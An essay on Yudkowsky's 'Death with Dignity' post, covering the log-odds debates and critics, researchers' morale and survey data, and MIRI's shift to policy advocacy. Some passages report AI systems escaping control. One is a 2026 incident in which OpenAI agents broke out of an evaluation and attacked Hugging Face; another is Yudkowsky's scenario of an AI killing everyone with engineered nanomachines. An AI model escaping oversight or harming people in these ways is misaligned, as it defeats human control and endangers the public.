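Contributions measured in bits can be added together. Starting from a 1% chance of survival, one project worth a bit raises the chance to about 2%, and six more of the same size raise it to 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and finally 56%. Each project doubles the odds, but the first adds about one percentage point and the seventh about 17, only because it comes last. People who judged their work by percentage points would be tempted to skip the early projects, and then nobody would reach the later ones. Yudkowsky asked himself in the post whether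 humanity would survive if people contributed enough bits. He answered yes, but told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected only a handful of useful projects and a good deal of bad news.

Christiano, whose work the post had written off, replied that he disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its words. But he liked the log odds, because they let people with very different risk estimates agree about the value of a piece of research. Suppose, he said, that Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99%, Christiano puts it at 20%, and somebody makes a spectacular breakthrough. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10%, which halves the risk, while Yudkowsky's might fall to 98%, which cuts it by about a hundredth. They seem to disagree wildly about whether the breakthrough mattered. But Christiano's estimate of the chance of survival has risen from 80% to 90%, a gain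 of 1.17 bits in log odds, and Yudkowsky's from 1% to 2%, a gain of 1.01 bits.

The comments also include an analogy that doesn't use logarithms. A plane has crashed at sea, and the survivors know that land lies to the west. An optimist thinks it is just over the horizon and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum and which way to go next.

Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds an unknown threshold t, and that this quality is uncertain, following a bell-shaped logistic distribution with mean m and scale s. The natural log odds of success are then (m − t)/s. A given increase in m adds the same amount to the log odds whatever t is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about t will agree on the value of the work, measured in log odds. Real disagreements about AI are seldom limited to t. Yudkowsky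 thought that much of the field's research had no bearing on the real problem, which is a disagreement about m.

### Where counting in bits goes wrong

Log odds and plain probability rank fixed, certain outcomes in the same order, because whatever raises one raises the other. The rankings can differ when the outcomes are uncertain.

One commenter compared a plan that gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble gives a higher average chance of survival, 0.55%. But its log odds average about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the first plan, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the first plan and make extinction more likely. When the chance of survival is above 50%, maximising average log odds leads to too much gambling instead.

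The same person would also have a reason to avoid finding things out. Suppose humanity's chances are equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and a study would show which. Before the study, the best estimate is 0.55%, or −7.5 bits. Afterwards, the average is −8.3 bits. The study appears to reduce dignity by 0.8 bits, though it changes only what people know. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, whose first rule was to go on living in the real world however sad it is.

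A commenter defended the measure in a reply by comparing it to betting. A gambler offered a 51% chance of doubling all his money and a 49% chance of losing it would come out ahead on average, but he should refuse if he expects more chances to bet later, because a bankrupt can't take them. The commenter argued that while the chance of survival is very low, people should likewise collect modest improvements that build on one another and avoid risking everything on one attempt. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," the commenter wrote, adding that chasing bits makes sense only until the odds are no longer dreadful.

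The first commenter was not entirely satisfied. Anyone who expects a long run of successful one-bit projects should already have raised their estimate of survival, since a forecast ought to include everything the forecaster expects. A person can't sensibly put humanity's chance at 1% while also expecting seven such projects to succeed. Yudkowsky avoided this contradiction because he expected few successes and plenty of setbacks. The measure therefore can't provide grounds for optimism, and can only help a pessimist see which actions would improve the odds.

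Yudkowsky used absolute probability to decide how much of his life to spend on the problem. He wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard. He explained this by the shape of the success curve, which is steepest at 50%. A small gain in log odds there raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much as the same gain does at 1%. He recommended log odds for choosing among projects when the chance of survival was close to zero. Using the two measures for different decisions makes sense, but readers who took only the idea of dignity points from the post could conclude that a one-bit gain in log odds is worth the same sacrifice at any probability.

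### Objections to dying as a goal

Most critics accepted the forecast, at least for the sake of argument, and attacked the attitude. Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy under different names, and that the name mattered. He called his "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Trying to limit the damage almost always fails against a strong enough position, so a player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards, if drawn, would still allow a win (the "outs"), and to play as though one of them is coming. In alignment, Ladish wrote, this might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, by searching for new research ideas, exceptionally talented people, or policies that would buy time.

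Several commenters thought this metaphor was the more dangerous one. They argued that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI, so a person who believes they have found the only one may wreck several others they hadn't noticed. Some apparent outs, such as a reckless plan to delay AI, could do enormous harm. It is also much easier to invent a plan that causes damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few people who misread the advice could outweigh the good done by many who understood it. Ladish accepted that this worry was legitimate, but he thought the more common failing was that people weren't trying to come up with good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had sapped the researcher's motivation.

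Another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, criticized using dignity points as motivation. He asked readers to imagine that their mother is starving behind a professionally built vault door and that they are not burglars. He thought it would be strange to advise them to look for dignified plans, such as ones that would work if the door were badly installed, and not to get their hopes up about opening it. They could look for a way to get her out while knowing that they would probably fail, and Turner thought this search would produce better plans, including more dignified ones.

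Turner thought Yudkowsky's advice in an older essay was wiser. There Yudkowsky had warned that people who aim to "try their best" are easily satisfied, because almost any effort can count as their best, and had told them to win or fail. Yudkowsky could answer that a bit of dignity is a real improvement in the odds of survival, which nobody earns merely by trying. But nobody can measure those odds to within a bit, so in practice people would have to award the points to themselves, and they could be as easily satisfied as Yudkowsky had warned.

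The simplest complaint was about the phrase itself. When Ladish searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The words ordinarily mean accepting death and no longer fighting it. One commenter pointed out that a dying patient may refuse resuscitation because they value dignity above a longer life, and that this does not maximise their log odds of survival. The most popular early reply to the post was an obscene refusal, whose writer found the goal emotionally "tantamount to giving up". Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which would have been just as accurate.

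Yudkowsky's defenders said that he was using "dignity" in its dictionary sense of deserving respect, and that a civilisation which fights to the end deserves more respect. Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview about coping with the fear of extinction, describes a form of acceptance that is "not resignation". Her example is a patient who is probably dying, accepts the odds, and does everything possible to improve them. This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But the phrase he chose was already associated with terminally ill patients who choose to die, and many people who hear it will never read his definition.

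### What the attitude is meant to prevent

*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short defence on the same forum, begins with somebody who cares greatly about survival but thinks that nothing they can do gives it a decent chance. People in that position often do nothing, even though some actions would help more than others. The post gives three ways out of this paralysis. The person could learn not to be discouraged by poor odds, but few people manage it. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work. Or they could change their goal from surviving to improving the odds of survival, which is achievable even when survival isn't.

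The case for the third option is that one false belief leads to others. A person who insists that their plan will work must also believe that the obstacles are small, that critics are mistaken and that there is enough time, and each of these beliefs will spoil other decisions. A modified goal does less damage, though the defence concedes that such a goal does some, and that it resembles the "trying to try" that Yudkowsky had once mocked. The defence also compares him to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight until their last breath without talking themselves into expecting a miracle.

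A second argument in the defence, from the comments on Ladish's reply, is that dignity offers a rough way to compare plans whose chances of success are too small to judge. When every plan appears to leave the chance of survival at zero, people cannot say which is most likely to succeed. They might still be able to say which is more dignified, because they can often see that one effort is more serious than another long before they can put a number on either.

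Both points are reasonable, though neither requires the word "dying", and Turner's vault example shows that a person can keep the original goal without deceiving themselves about the odds. Probably only some people can do this. If so, the attitude Yudkowsky recommended is useful for a minority who would otherwise freeze or fool themselves, but he presented it as though it suited everybody who shared his forecast.

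### Despair, but not resignation

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a later essay, lists four questions for anyone who expects the worst: what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. Readers could take Yudkowsky's post as a surrender or a call to action because his answers to these questions suggest different conclusions. He believed that survival was practically impossible, but he wanted people to keep trying to raise the odds and to pay attention to the world as it is. He was less consistent about feelings, refusing to pretend that he didn't mind the planet's death but telling readers not to set their hearts on preventing it.

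The post expresses despair. Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and repeatedly told readers not to get their hopes up. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, he was asked how he would redirect other researchers if he could. He first answered "I don't know", and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He did hope for a miracle, and philosophers who require only that a hoped-for thing be possible would say he hadn't lost hope. But he couldn't say what the miracle would be, and he advised people not to expect it.

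Yudkowsky was not resigned. When his imagined questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, he answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve humanity's log odds of survival. The one hint of resignation is his remark that he was trying a little less hard and could be kind to himself about it, though he may have said this out of tiredness without conceding defeat. His institute, MIRI, continued its work, but announced in a later strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

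Yudkowsky's despair was narrower than it seemed. In April 2022, he wrote that the problem wasn't mainly a matter of getting people to listen, and he named no government that might step in. Within a year, he was asking governments to shut down the most advanced AI development.

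## How younger researchers reacted

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that most of the about 125 alignment researchers who responded in spring 2024 were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field. Many of them therefore started working on alignment at about the time one of the field's founders was telling them it wouldn't succeed.

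### The first readers

The comments under Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post include some of the earliest reactions, though commenters seldom gave their age or said whether they worked on AI. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears. The reader said some people seemed to cope well with the idea of doom but others didn't, and asked for guidance on how to live with it. The reader also guessed, from impression alone, that between 10% and 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly", and worried that burnout would seriously harm a field with so few researchers.

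A climate activist replied that their movement had already faced this problem. So many members had become too depressed to act that depression was becoming one of the main threats to the campaign. The activists now ran training on it and asked one another which kinds of work they could keep up for another decade. They had found that people could have the kind of hope that drives action without being optimistic.

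Another commenter was angry that so many people had upvoted the post. They said it made them feel they were "going crazy", and they didn't expect the post to make anyone happier or better at reducing the risk.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Devin said they found the word "dignity" upsetting in a piece by Soares. Another user apologised, but didn't know whether complaints like this would persuade Soares or Yudkowsky to drop the word. The user suggested that if a phrase motivates some people and demoralises others, somebody could explain how to make a web browser replace it with something sillier. The two eventually more or less agreed that a phrase may help someone think about the problem but still be bad for recruiting other people.

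Some readers took the post as a call to action. One wrote that it had made them realise "we actually have no idea what to do" and had finally convinced them to work on alignment. Another decided they couldn't leave the problem to the experts, and a third wondered whether trying to prevent a catastrophe might be worth more than a well-paid job. A fourth asked how to help without doing research. Another user tested them by asking for five or six ways that a conference on AI safety could do more harm than good. The answers included a press scandal and a bus crash killing several key researchers, and the user recommended that the fourth reader try building up the movement.

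The reader whom the post had finally convinced planned to spend four days thinking about alignment, starting with how to formalise human values. They lived in Europe and knew of no organisations there that did such work, so they thought it would probably remain a hobby. Comments like this show that a reader felt resolved soon after reading, but are little evidence of what that person was doing a year later.

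A few readers reached the conclusion Yudkowsky had tried hardest to rule out. One argued that people should break moral rules if doing so improved the odds of success by even one in a hundred thousand. Someone proposed that researchers work in pairs, with one controlling an electrode wired to the other's pleasure centres. Others repeated Yudkowsky's point that people misjudge such tiny odds, and one warned that frightened people would grow more reckless as the danger approached. None of these schemes came close to being a plan, but they show a harm that people miss if they ask only whether hopeless messages recruit or discourage.

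Everyone quoted here cared enough to write, so the quotes probably underrepresent readers who concluded that there was no point in continuing and had little reason to post.

### "A List of Lethalities" and its readers

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. Some critics said he was listing conclusions without arguing for them. One complained that he spent only a few paragraphs on the essential premises and never explained why imperfect attempts at alignment must end in doom under every likely design. That critic admitted not finishing the list, which weakens the complaint, but made a better point about strategy. If everyone survived for a while after the first such system arrived, alignment work could continue, but people would treat Yudkowsky and his institute as a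 laughing stock just when they were needed.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post of September 2026, describes how the list affected one reader over four years. The writer had read LessWrong for years without taking part. The list frightened them and seemed intellectually convincing, but the danger "didn't feel that real", and they did little about it.

They later became more involved in AI safety and came to prefer moderate forecasts of lost jobs and mass surveillance. They estimated the risk at 5–15%, a figure they now say was based mostly on mood. While their organisation was making a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they found the book increasingly silly and scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape from a laboratory during an evaluation. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face,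 a platform where developers share AI models.

The writer now thinks that a serious loss of control is the default path unless society responds, but that society probably will respond. They still feel scared, but describe the change as calming in some ways because their feelings and their reasoning finally agree. They are also more confident that their work is worthwhile. Another forum user replied that they had gone through the same change, prompted by a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

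The list may still have had some influence, since the writer was working for an AI safety organisation by 2026. But the writer credits the attack on Hugging Face. They suspect they had earlier settled on moderate views partly because those views were emotionally tolerable. If so, they had found ways not to feel the force of the list's argument, and an actual incident was harder to ignore. This is one person's account, written soon after the incident.

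Established researchers had been losing confidence before the incident. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* (2026) asked whether the AI safety community had passed a point after which doom was likely and effectively outside its control. The writer had helped to propose responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies would stop development if tests found dangerous capabilities that their safeguards couldn't handle. The answer was no, but the question had begun to feel unavoidable, and the writer gave five reasons for being more pessimistic than in 2024:

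- companies had weakened their voluntary commitments, including Anthropic, which had pioneered them;
- AI was progressing fast enough that nobody could rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028;
- the most ambitious technical research had not paid off in a big way;
- Anthropic now employed most of the field's skilled people, so mistakes or self-serving reasoning there would matter more;
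- the US administration, in the writer's view, openly opposed AI safety work and made international cooperation harder.

Commenters disputed the fourth point, noting that many groups elsewhere work on policy and public opinion. None of the five points is that Yudkowsky or anyone else had lost hope. Younger colleagues may become gloomy because they see the same events as their seniors, not because their seniors are gloomy, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the cause.

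### What surveys of the field have found

The best recent figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, discussed in July 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. His team asked people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes whether the work caused them psychological difficulties. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. The median respondent reported six difficulties from a list. Among respondents, 52% said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder.

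| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The answers closest to despair come near the bottom. Overwork and guilt seem to wear down more of these people than hopelessness does. One respondent said that when the need in the world is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". People under strain were probably more likely to answer the survey, but anyone who had already left because of the strain would not have been asked. The sample also included people who worked on farm animals and had no particular reason to fear AI.

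A commenter questioned whether the work was unusually harmful, and used an AI model to find comparable figures for universities. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety preferred to blame the burden of saving the world because that was more flattering than blaming long hours and competition for status. Another objected that academics have poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded. The first commenter replied that much of the field was insecure too. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months.

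A smaller survey in Australia and New Zealand fits this explanation. Its organiser interviewed 35 people who worked in AI safety or hoped to, then surveyed 37. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. Among the obstacles they faced, respondents rated a shortage of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors highest. None of the 15 obstacles the organiser had drawn from the interviews was a belief that the cause was lost.

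AE Studio's 2024 survey dealt more directly with hope. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported how alignment researchers rated statements and how they expected their colleagues to rate them. Most didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived, and more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. But they were more optimistic about making significant progress in time than they expected their colleagues to be. They also wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years.

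So researchers believed the people around them were gloomier than they really were. A few prominent pessimists could produce this effect by being heard more often than everyone else. Some respondents complained that a few thought leaders had too much influence over the field, but the survey didn't test the connection. The survey also reached researchers mainly through posts on forums, where pessimists are easy to find. AE Studio had an interest in showing that existing approaches to alignment fell short, because it wanted to draw attention to neglected ones.

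Risk estimates don't suggest that the field lost hope after 2022 either. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an older survey of people working on AI risk, reported median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of the field's leaders gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The questions and respondents differed, so this comparison could hide a moderate shift in either direction.

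### Advice for colleagues in distress

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wouldn't suggest his "dignity" framing to everyone, because people's minds work so differently. They advised readers to try several attitudes, keep whichever worked in practice, and be very picky about advice.

Another forum poster told discouraged researchers not to read too much into their frustration, arguing that work at the edge of knowledge always feels confusing and that heavier-than-air flight seemed years away shortly before it succeeded. This is a fair reason not to treat a bad month as evidence of doom. But research also feels confusing when the answer is decades away, so the frustration is no reason for optimism either.

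*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), the podcast interview, gave more detailed advice. Rodriguez introduced it with a remark about a grandfather who had expected the Nazis to take over the world. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk had told her that their patients often live in a low-grade state of emergency, compulsively checking for news and unable to rest. Greenberg warned that a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, weighing the evidence for and against a worry, does not help these patients, because they have usually weighed it already and still think the danger is real.

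Greenberg advised choosing a few trusted sources of AI news and ignoring the rest. A friend of his is afraid of flying but flies regularly, studying the forecast each time and cancelling if the weather looks doubtful. The friend never gets less afraid, because he learns that flying is safe only for people who watch the weather constantly. In the same way, someone who reads every item of AI news may come to feel that reading it keeps them safe.

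He also thought that guilt can drive people to work hard but does them a lot of harm and may end in burnout. He recommended trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with others, on small projects first. When Rodriguez asked how much anxiety would be proportionate to such enormous problems, he answered that constant alarm is unhealthy, and that even athletes who care only about winning at the Olympics need real rest.

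Getting people to use the help available may be harder than finding good advice. A professional coach wrote in 2026 that the community had plenty of therapists and coaches, but that the coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from it outside conferences in nearly five years. Others recommended a list of therapists who understand the field, peer support groups and less admiration for people who overwork.

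### Whether despair recruits or repels

The field kept attracting newcomers after 2022, which suggests that public despair didn't drive them away in large numbers. About 60% of the researchers in the AE Studio sample had entered the field within the previous two years. MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in alignment research, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and only 4–7% more recently, and it reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. But these figures don't show that despair recruited anyone, because ChatGPT was released, funding grew and public interest in AI rose sharply in the same years.

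The evidence that despair repels people is mostly anecdotal. One commenter's brother decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following, and a leading researcher told Ladish that Yudkowsky's predictions had made them less motivated. Departures alone prove little, since people also leave for other reasons. Transformer reported that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he was optimistic. A better test would be to ask newcomers why they joined the field, then ask those who later left why they did.

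The recruits' own words suggest that a bleak message can attract people by showing that help is needed, even if they don't accept its forecast. The reader who finally committed to alignment had learned that the experts had no solution and might need help. The reader who refused to leave the problem to the experts didn't accept Yudkowsky's forecast, writing of him, "He is not a god". That reader was rather happy at the thought of seeing a utopia within their lifetime, and said it would be sad to die a few years too early.

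## Yudkowsky's warnings to a mass audience

Most readers of the "Death with Dignity" post already knew Yudkowsky's arguments. In February 2023 he presented them to cryptocurrency investors on the podcast Bankless. Within six weeks he also published an article in *TIME* and gave a three-hour interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman. He told all three audiences to expect human extinction, but during those weeks he changed his mind about what anyone could usefully do to prevent it.

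### The Bankless interview

The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to talk about ChatGPT and then move on to crypto. Yudkowsky told them that ChatGPT was too weak to be dangerous. He was worried about a system that could outdo all of humanity at every mental task, and he compared it to the chess program Stockfish. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move without playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. He said he likewise couldn't foresee how a superintelligence would act, only that it would get what it wanted. Like Soares, he argued from evolution that nobody knows how to choose what a trained system wants.

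He also described one way it might happen, in which an AI emails instructions to a laboratory, builds microscopic machines that he called diamondoid bacteria, and kills everyone on Earth in the same second. A forum reader searched for the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and found nobody using it except Yudkowsky and people quoting him. He had offered the scenario only as a plan he could think of himself, and added that a smarter mind might find a better one. Still, it was probably the most memorable part of his case and the easiest to dismiss.

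Adams asked what a good outcome would look like. "It looks like me being wrong," Yudkowsky said. When Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost, he replied that he would keep fighting, which he wouldn't do if he had "literally zero hope". But he couldn't say how he would fight. He was on sabbatical, burned out after 20 years, and most of MIRI's lines of research had failed. He had no good answer for listeners who wanted to help, beyond asking them not to make things worse.

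Earlier in the interview, Hoffman had asked Yudkowsky to imagine controlling AI for the rest of the 2020s. Yudkowsky had said he would shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI systems. But he saw no way to get real governments to do this, and he told the hosts that "anybody who's hoping for a political solution has frankly not understood the technical problem".

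The hosts took it hard and dropped the rest of their agenda because it no longer seemed to matter. Adams compared himself to a patient asking a doctor how long he had left. Yudkowsky guessed three to 15 years and doubted it would be 50. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams warned listeners not to go on unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said he wanted to refute Yudkowsky but didn't know enough even to disagree. On 21 February the hosts released Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), a recording of their reactions. Such recordings usually went only to paying subscribers, but the hosts said they were making this one public because humanity's fate might depend on it. They also sold the interview as a digital collectible and promised a tenth of the proceeds to MIRI. Their blurb for Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* summed up Yudkowsky's view as "we're already too late. Humanity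 is doomed," but left out that he was still fighting and might be wrong.

### Answering the forecast

In a follow-up session, Adams relayed the complaint that every generation expects to be the last, and that AI was merely the newest doomsday after nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials. If nuclear weapons are the only earlier case and the world survived them, the rule puts the chance that AI destroys it at one in three. A longer list of false alarms lowers the figure, but he thought people could learn whether this alarm was true only by studying the technology, not the people raising the alarm. He said governments could foresee what a nuclear war would do, and nobody stood to gain by starting one. By contrast, he compared AI to a laundry detergent that produces gold until somebody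 piles up too much of it and ignites the atmosphere, with no way to calculate how much is too much.

Adams had asked which other experts to consult, and Yudkowsky named several who disagreed with him, including Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson soon appeared on Bankless in an episode titled *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, published a long reply on LessWrong that March, answering Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time. He mainly disputed the comparison between AI training and evolution. Pope argued that evolution shaped human genes, which only influence how a brain learns, whereas engineers adjust an AI's network directly. He therefore thought that learning within one person's lifetime was the closer parallel. Yudkowsky had used ice cream, which didn't exist when humans evolved, to illustrate how a trained mind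 can end up wanting something it wasn't trained to want. Pope replied that people like ice cream because eating it set off the brain's reward system and they learned to want more, which is roughly what someone who understood the training would expect.

If Pope is right, the comparison gives less reason for alarm, but engineers may still be unable to reliably give a system the goals they intend. Whether or not his reply convinced frightened listeners, it was useful because it showed them which step of the argument to examine, which calling Yudkowsky a doomer would not have done.

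### The call for a worldwide shutdown

On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he hadn't signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved.

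He also explained why he had become more willing to ask. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that AI might kill everyone, often said that perhaps nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope" after 20 years of trying to get the industry to take him seriously. He wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened. In April 2022 he had told people to prepare for a miracle, though he could not say what it would be.

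The article came up at a White House press briefing. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum sent it to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought the experts' worry was reason enough to slow development drastically. Another found the article overwrought but also wanted safeguards. Four friends are too few to show how the wider public reacted.

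Forum members argued mostly about enforcement. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Supporters compared this with states' existing efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One cited an Israeli air raid on an Iraqi reactor that hadn't led to war, but conceded that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A critic replied that bombing data centres in nuclear-armed China would be suicidal.

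Another critic wrote that the plan made sense if the risk from AI was above 99%, as Yudkowsky believed, but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%. The risk estimate doesn't settle the question alone. Write a for the amount by which the ban lowers the chance of extinction, n for the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war, and h for the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The ban is worth having if

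a > n × h.

To take invented numbers, if the ban added five percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war half as bad as extinction, its expected harm would equal 2.5 points of extinction risk. Someone who thinks the ban would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10% should then accept it, but someone who thinks it would cut the risk only from 99% to 98% should refuse. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether the ban would work. A third commenter argued more generally that people whose estimates are far from those of most experts should be slow to take extreme action, but thought this applied less to Yudkowsky because he was only advising governments that would also hear from other experts.

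### Advice to the young

Fridman's interview appeared at the end of March. TwinMind, a service that summarises recordings, gives Yudkowsky's advice to young people as "Don't expect it to be a long life", followed by a warning not to put their happiness into the far future. Fridman asked whether there was anything left worth fighting for. Yudkowsky replied that he would go down fighting, and that young people could be ready to help if he turned out to be wrong. He said a public outcry might do some good if it aimed at shutting down the GPU clusters, but he didn't expect one.

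Yudkowsky may have meant a life far longer than 80 years when he spoke of a long life. He told Fridman that he had grown up on transhumanist books, whose writers hope that technology will greatly extend human lives, and had never expected to die at 80. But most people who hear the advice will take it to mean that they won't reach old age. On its own, the remark is fatalistic, with no condition or remedy, and it was addressed to people with little power over AI companies. He had proposed a remedy in *TIME* that same week, but people who saw only this remark would not have known that.

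### MIRI turns to policy

Yudkowsky's institute followed him into politics. MIRI (2024) announced the change on 5 January 2024, in a post by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent extinction, but he saw "a glimmer of hope" because policymakers and others had begun to discuss the danger more seriously since ChatGPT. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communicate with a broad audience, and continue its research, which would probably get less attention than the other two aims.

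A halt would only buy time. Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humans at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted to make people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and then leave the problem to them. One commenter on the announcement thought that such technology was many decades away. Another worried that MIRI would have little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research.

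In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, Gretta Duleba (2024) set out how MIRI meant to persuade governments. Duleba named policymakers, their advisers and the public as the main audiences, and didn't expect to win over most credentialed AI experts. As a smaller first step, MIRI asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch" so that they could stop development later if they decided to.

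Duleba also gave a practical reason for candour in her strategy. She feared that politicians, who normally compromise, would whittle a ban down until it no longer worked. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. She wrote that MIRI wanted to shatter the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable in public debate, rather than shift it. Bourgon made a milder argument in his post, that speaking openly about a neglected subject makes it easier for others to discuss it.

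On Bankless, Yudkowsky had given a bleaker reason for being frank: "When everything is in ruins, you might as well speak the truth". He had also said that, according to friends, researchers at OpenAI were very worried in private but felt unable to say so in public. These are all arguments that candour is useful or does no harm, which is a separate matter from whether researchers have a duty to be candid.

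MIRI had money for the new work. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it held just over two years of reserves, so it had dropped plans for its first formal fundraiser since 2019.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, was MIRI's largest attempt to reach the public. Its title is harder to misquote than most of what Yudkowsky said in 2023. The blurb writers at Bankless could leave out the conditions he stated in a long interview, but anyone who repeats the book's title also repeats its condition, which implies the remedy of not building superhuman AI.

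Most criticism of the book was about its forecast. Clara Collier, reviewing it for *Asterisk Magazine*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks for years, and that his conclusions hadn't changed even though today's systems are very different from those he imagined in 2008. She also thought training AI on human writing might give it human values.

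A MIRI employee, speaking for themselves, replied on the forum that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. They said that any system able to do what people most want from it would be very hard to align, and that trained networks were worse than hand-written programs because nobody understands their workings. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but if the forecast holds for every kind of AI, few technical advances could make those who believe it more hopeful. Another forum member accused the employee of defending the claim that alignment is hard, when the book makes the much stronger claim that everyone will die. This critic argued that an AI might defeat humanity and still decide to strike a deal with it.

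Around the beginning of 2026, the same employee told prospective donors that MIRI was planning projects unlike any it had tried before. The employee considered the book a clear success, along with some of the institute's older theoretical research. The employee said a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The institute was still doing policy work through a technical governance team.

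### Whether he had given up

Yudkowsky's later campaigning shows that he wasn't resigned, but he wasn't resigned in 2022 either. It is weaker evidence that he had regained hope. In the 2023 follow-up session, a Bankless host quoted a MIRI colleague as saying that they had given up hope but not the fight, and Yudkowsky replied by asking what else there was to do. People who think like this will campaign whether or not they expect to win.

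Yudkowsky said he wrote in *TIME* because he had come to see a small chance of a political solution. In February 2023 he had thought one was out of reach, but by March ordinary people had reacted more sensibly than he expected. His institute, MIRI, then changed its priorities for similar reasons, which was a larger commitment than a change of tone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the institute as more hopeful about a treaty, but only "relatively speaking".

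Yudkowsky still despaired of technical work and had little hope for politics. Big Think quotes him on Ezra Klein's podcast recalling the day he realised that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". On Bankless, he had described a similar moment in 2015, after a conference on the dangers of AI that Elon Musk attended. This was probably the Puerto Rico meeting that briefly raised Soares's hopes. Yudkowsky had gone hoping that powerful people would finally act, but he thought the main result was the founding of OpenAI. He said he cried late at night, then went back to work for years until he had run out of things he knew how to try.

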